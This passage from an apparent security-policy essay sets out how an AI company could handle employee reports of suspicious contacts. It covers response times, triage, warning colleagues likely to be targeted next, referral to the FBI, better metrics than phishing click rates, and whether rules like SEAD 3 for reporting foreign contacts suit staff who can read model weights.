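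The team could promise that a person will acknowledge each report within one working hour, or within 15 minutes at any time of day if the employee has given something away. It should then tell the employee the outcome within a week, even if that is "we couldn't find out".

**Triage.** Someone sorts each report by what the attacker may already have, not by how sinister the story sounds.

| Priority | Example | First action |
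|---|---|---|
| Immediate | She signed in on a strange page, ran a file or is being threatened | Phone her, end her sessions and check what her account has done |
| Same day | A stranger asked about unpublished methods or offered money, or two people describe the same contact | Call her and look for others he has approached |
| Routine | A recruiter or new acquaintance "felt off" | Check the identity, record the report and compare it with earlier ones |

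If 2,000 employees each send two reports a year, the company will receive about 16 per working day. At ten minutes each, these would take one person less than three hours a day. The company can keep the threshold for reporting low as long as it plans for this work. If it doesn't, the replies will stop within a month or two, and then employees will stop reporting.

**Warning the likely next targets.** If a stranger has asked Dana about a training run, he will probably try her co-authors, teammates and others who worked on that run next. The team should write to them the same day with the name he used, his cover story and what he asked about, but not Dana's name. If he may have access to someone's account, the team should phone instead, because he could read a warning sent by email or chat. The team should also tell any real person he is impersonating.

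**Referral.** The company should contact the FBI, or the police or domestic security service outside the United States, about threats, offers of money for secrets, theft, or signs that a foreign service is involved. A company with no legal duty to report can still follow the contractors' practice of phoning the nearest field office and confirming in writing. This is much easier if someone has already met the agents there. Investigators may ask the company not to alert the suspect, but the team should not wait for their advice before cutting off a stolen session. Employees should not try to get the suspect to reveal more, and the company should never forbid them to contact the authorities directly.

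### Measures that are better than the click rate

Unlike the click rate, the time until the first report shows whether the security team had a chance to act. Suppose 200 people receive a phishing email and 25 would eventually click on it. Half of those clicks come in the first hour, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. The security team needs 15 minutes after the first report to delete the email from every inbox. If that report arrives after five minutes, about five people will have clicked before the email is deleted. If it arrives after three hours, about 22 will have. Without any report, training as effective as San Diego's would also have reduced the clicks from 25 to about 22.

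The click timing is an assumption, and the advantage largely disappears when the attacker writes to only one person. The useful measure then is how long that person takes to call after realising the mistake. The security team should also track how long it takes to contain an attack after a report, how often it replies on time, and which sensitive teams have reported nothing for a year. It can check on those teams by visiting them and asking.

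The total number of reports is a poor target, for the same reasons that DCSA's totals are hard to interpret. A sudden fall is still worth investigating, because it can be caused by a broken reporting button or by staff who are afraid to report. The number of people who report their own mistakes is also worth counting. An increase probably means that staff trust the team more, even if it may look bad.

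### Duties to report foreign friends and partners

SEAD 3 also requires clearance holders to report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, even if nothing about the person seems suspicious. The directive exempts limited or casual public contact. Some AI companies may be tempted to adopt a similar rule for everyone who can read model weights.

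Such a rule can catch some things that a rule about suspicious behaviour would miss. Two researchers may each report a new friend, and only the security team would notice that it is the same man. If the FBI later names someone as an intelligence officer, the company can quickly find out who knew him. Employees also don't have to judge whether a partner is suspicious, which people in love do poorly. But the rule depends on honest answers, which an employee already recruited by a foreign service will not give.

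Even clearance holders have trouble with the details of the reporting rules. When SEAD 3 took effect, Heather Jones (2017), in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities*, told staff of the US military's logistics agency to report "all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts", which is far broader than the directive. Ashley Jones, in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, complains that nearly every blog on clearances gives a deadline of five business days for reporting a foreign contact. The directive requires a report "as soon as possible", and the five days apply to changes in travel plans. The travel rules were also a burden, and the Defense Department acknowledged early on that more than a million cleared employees would find it hard to file each trip separately, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel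 Reporting*.

An AI company would have more trouble, because so many of its staff come from abroad. If it told 2,000 employees to report all their foreign friends, and each had ten, it would receive 20,000 reports. That is almost as many as DCSA gets about suspicious contacts from all of cleared industry in a year. Nearly all would describe old classmates, cousins and former colleagues. The rule might require a Chinese engineer to report most of the people she loves, and it would miss contacts who aren't foreign, such as an American colleague's talkative friend at a rival lab.

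Vague wording makes this worse. If the policy says "close or concerning foreign contacts", a cautious employee will report her foreign landlord, while another will decide that his foreign girlfriend is none of the company's business. If the girlfriend later starts asking about his work, he can't report it without admitting that he broke the rule months ago, so the rule prevents the report the company most needs.

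A better rule for staff without clearances covers conduct and conflicts of interest. They report anyone who seeks protected information, whatever that person's nationality. Part 117 also uses the words "regardless of nationality" for suspicious contacts. The rule on disclosing intimate relationships with people at customers, suppliers and competitors can also cover partners who work for any government's intelligence service. Cleared staff still have to follow SEAD 3, and the company should give them a one-page list of what they must report, with examples and the name of someone who will answer questions before they file a report.
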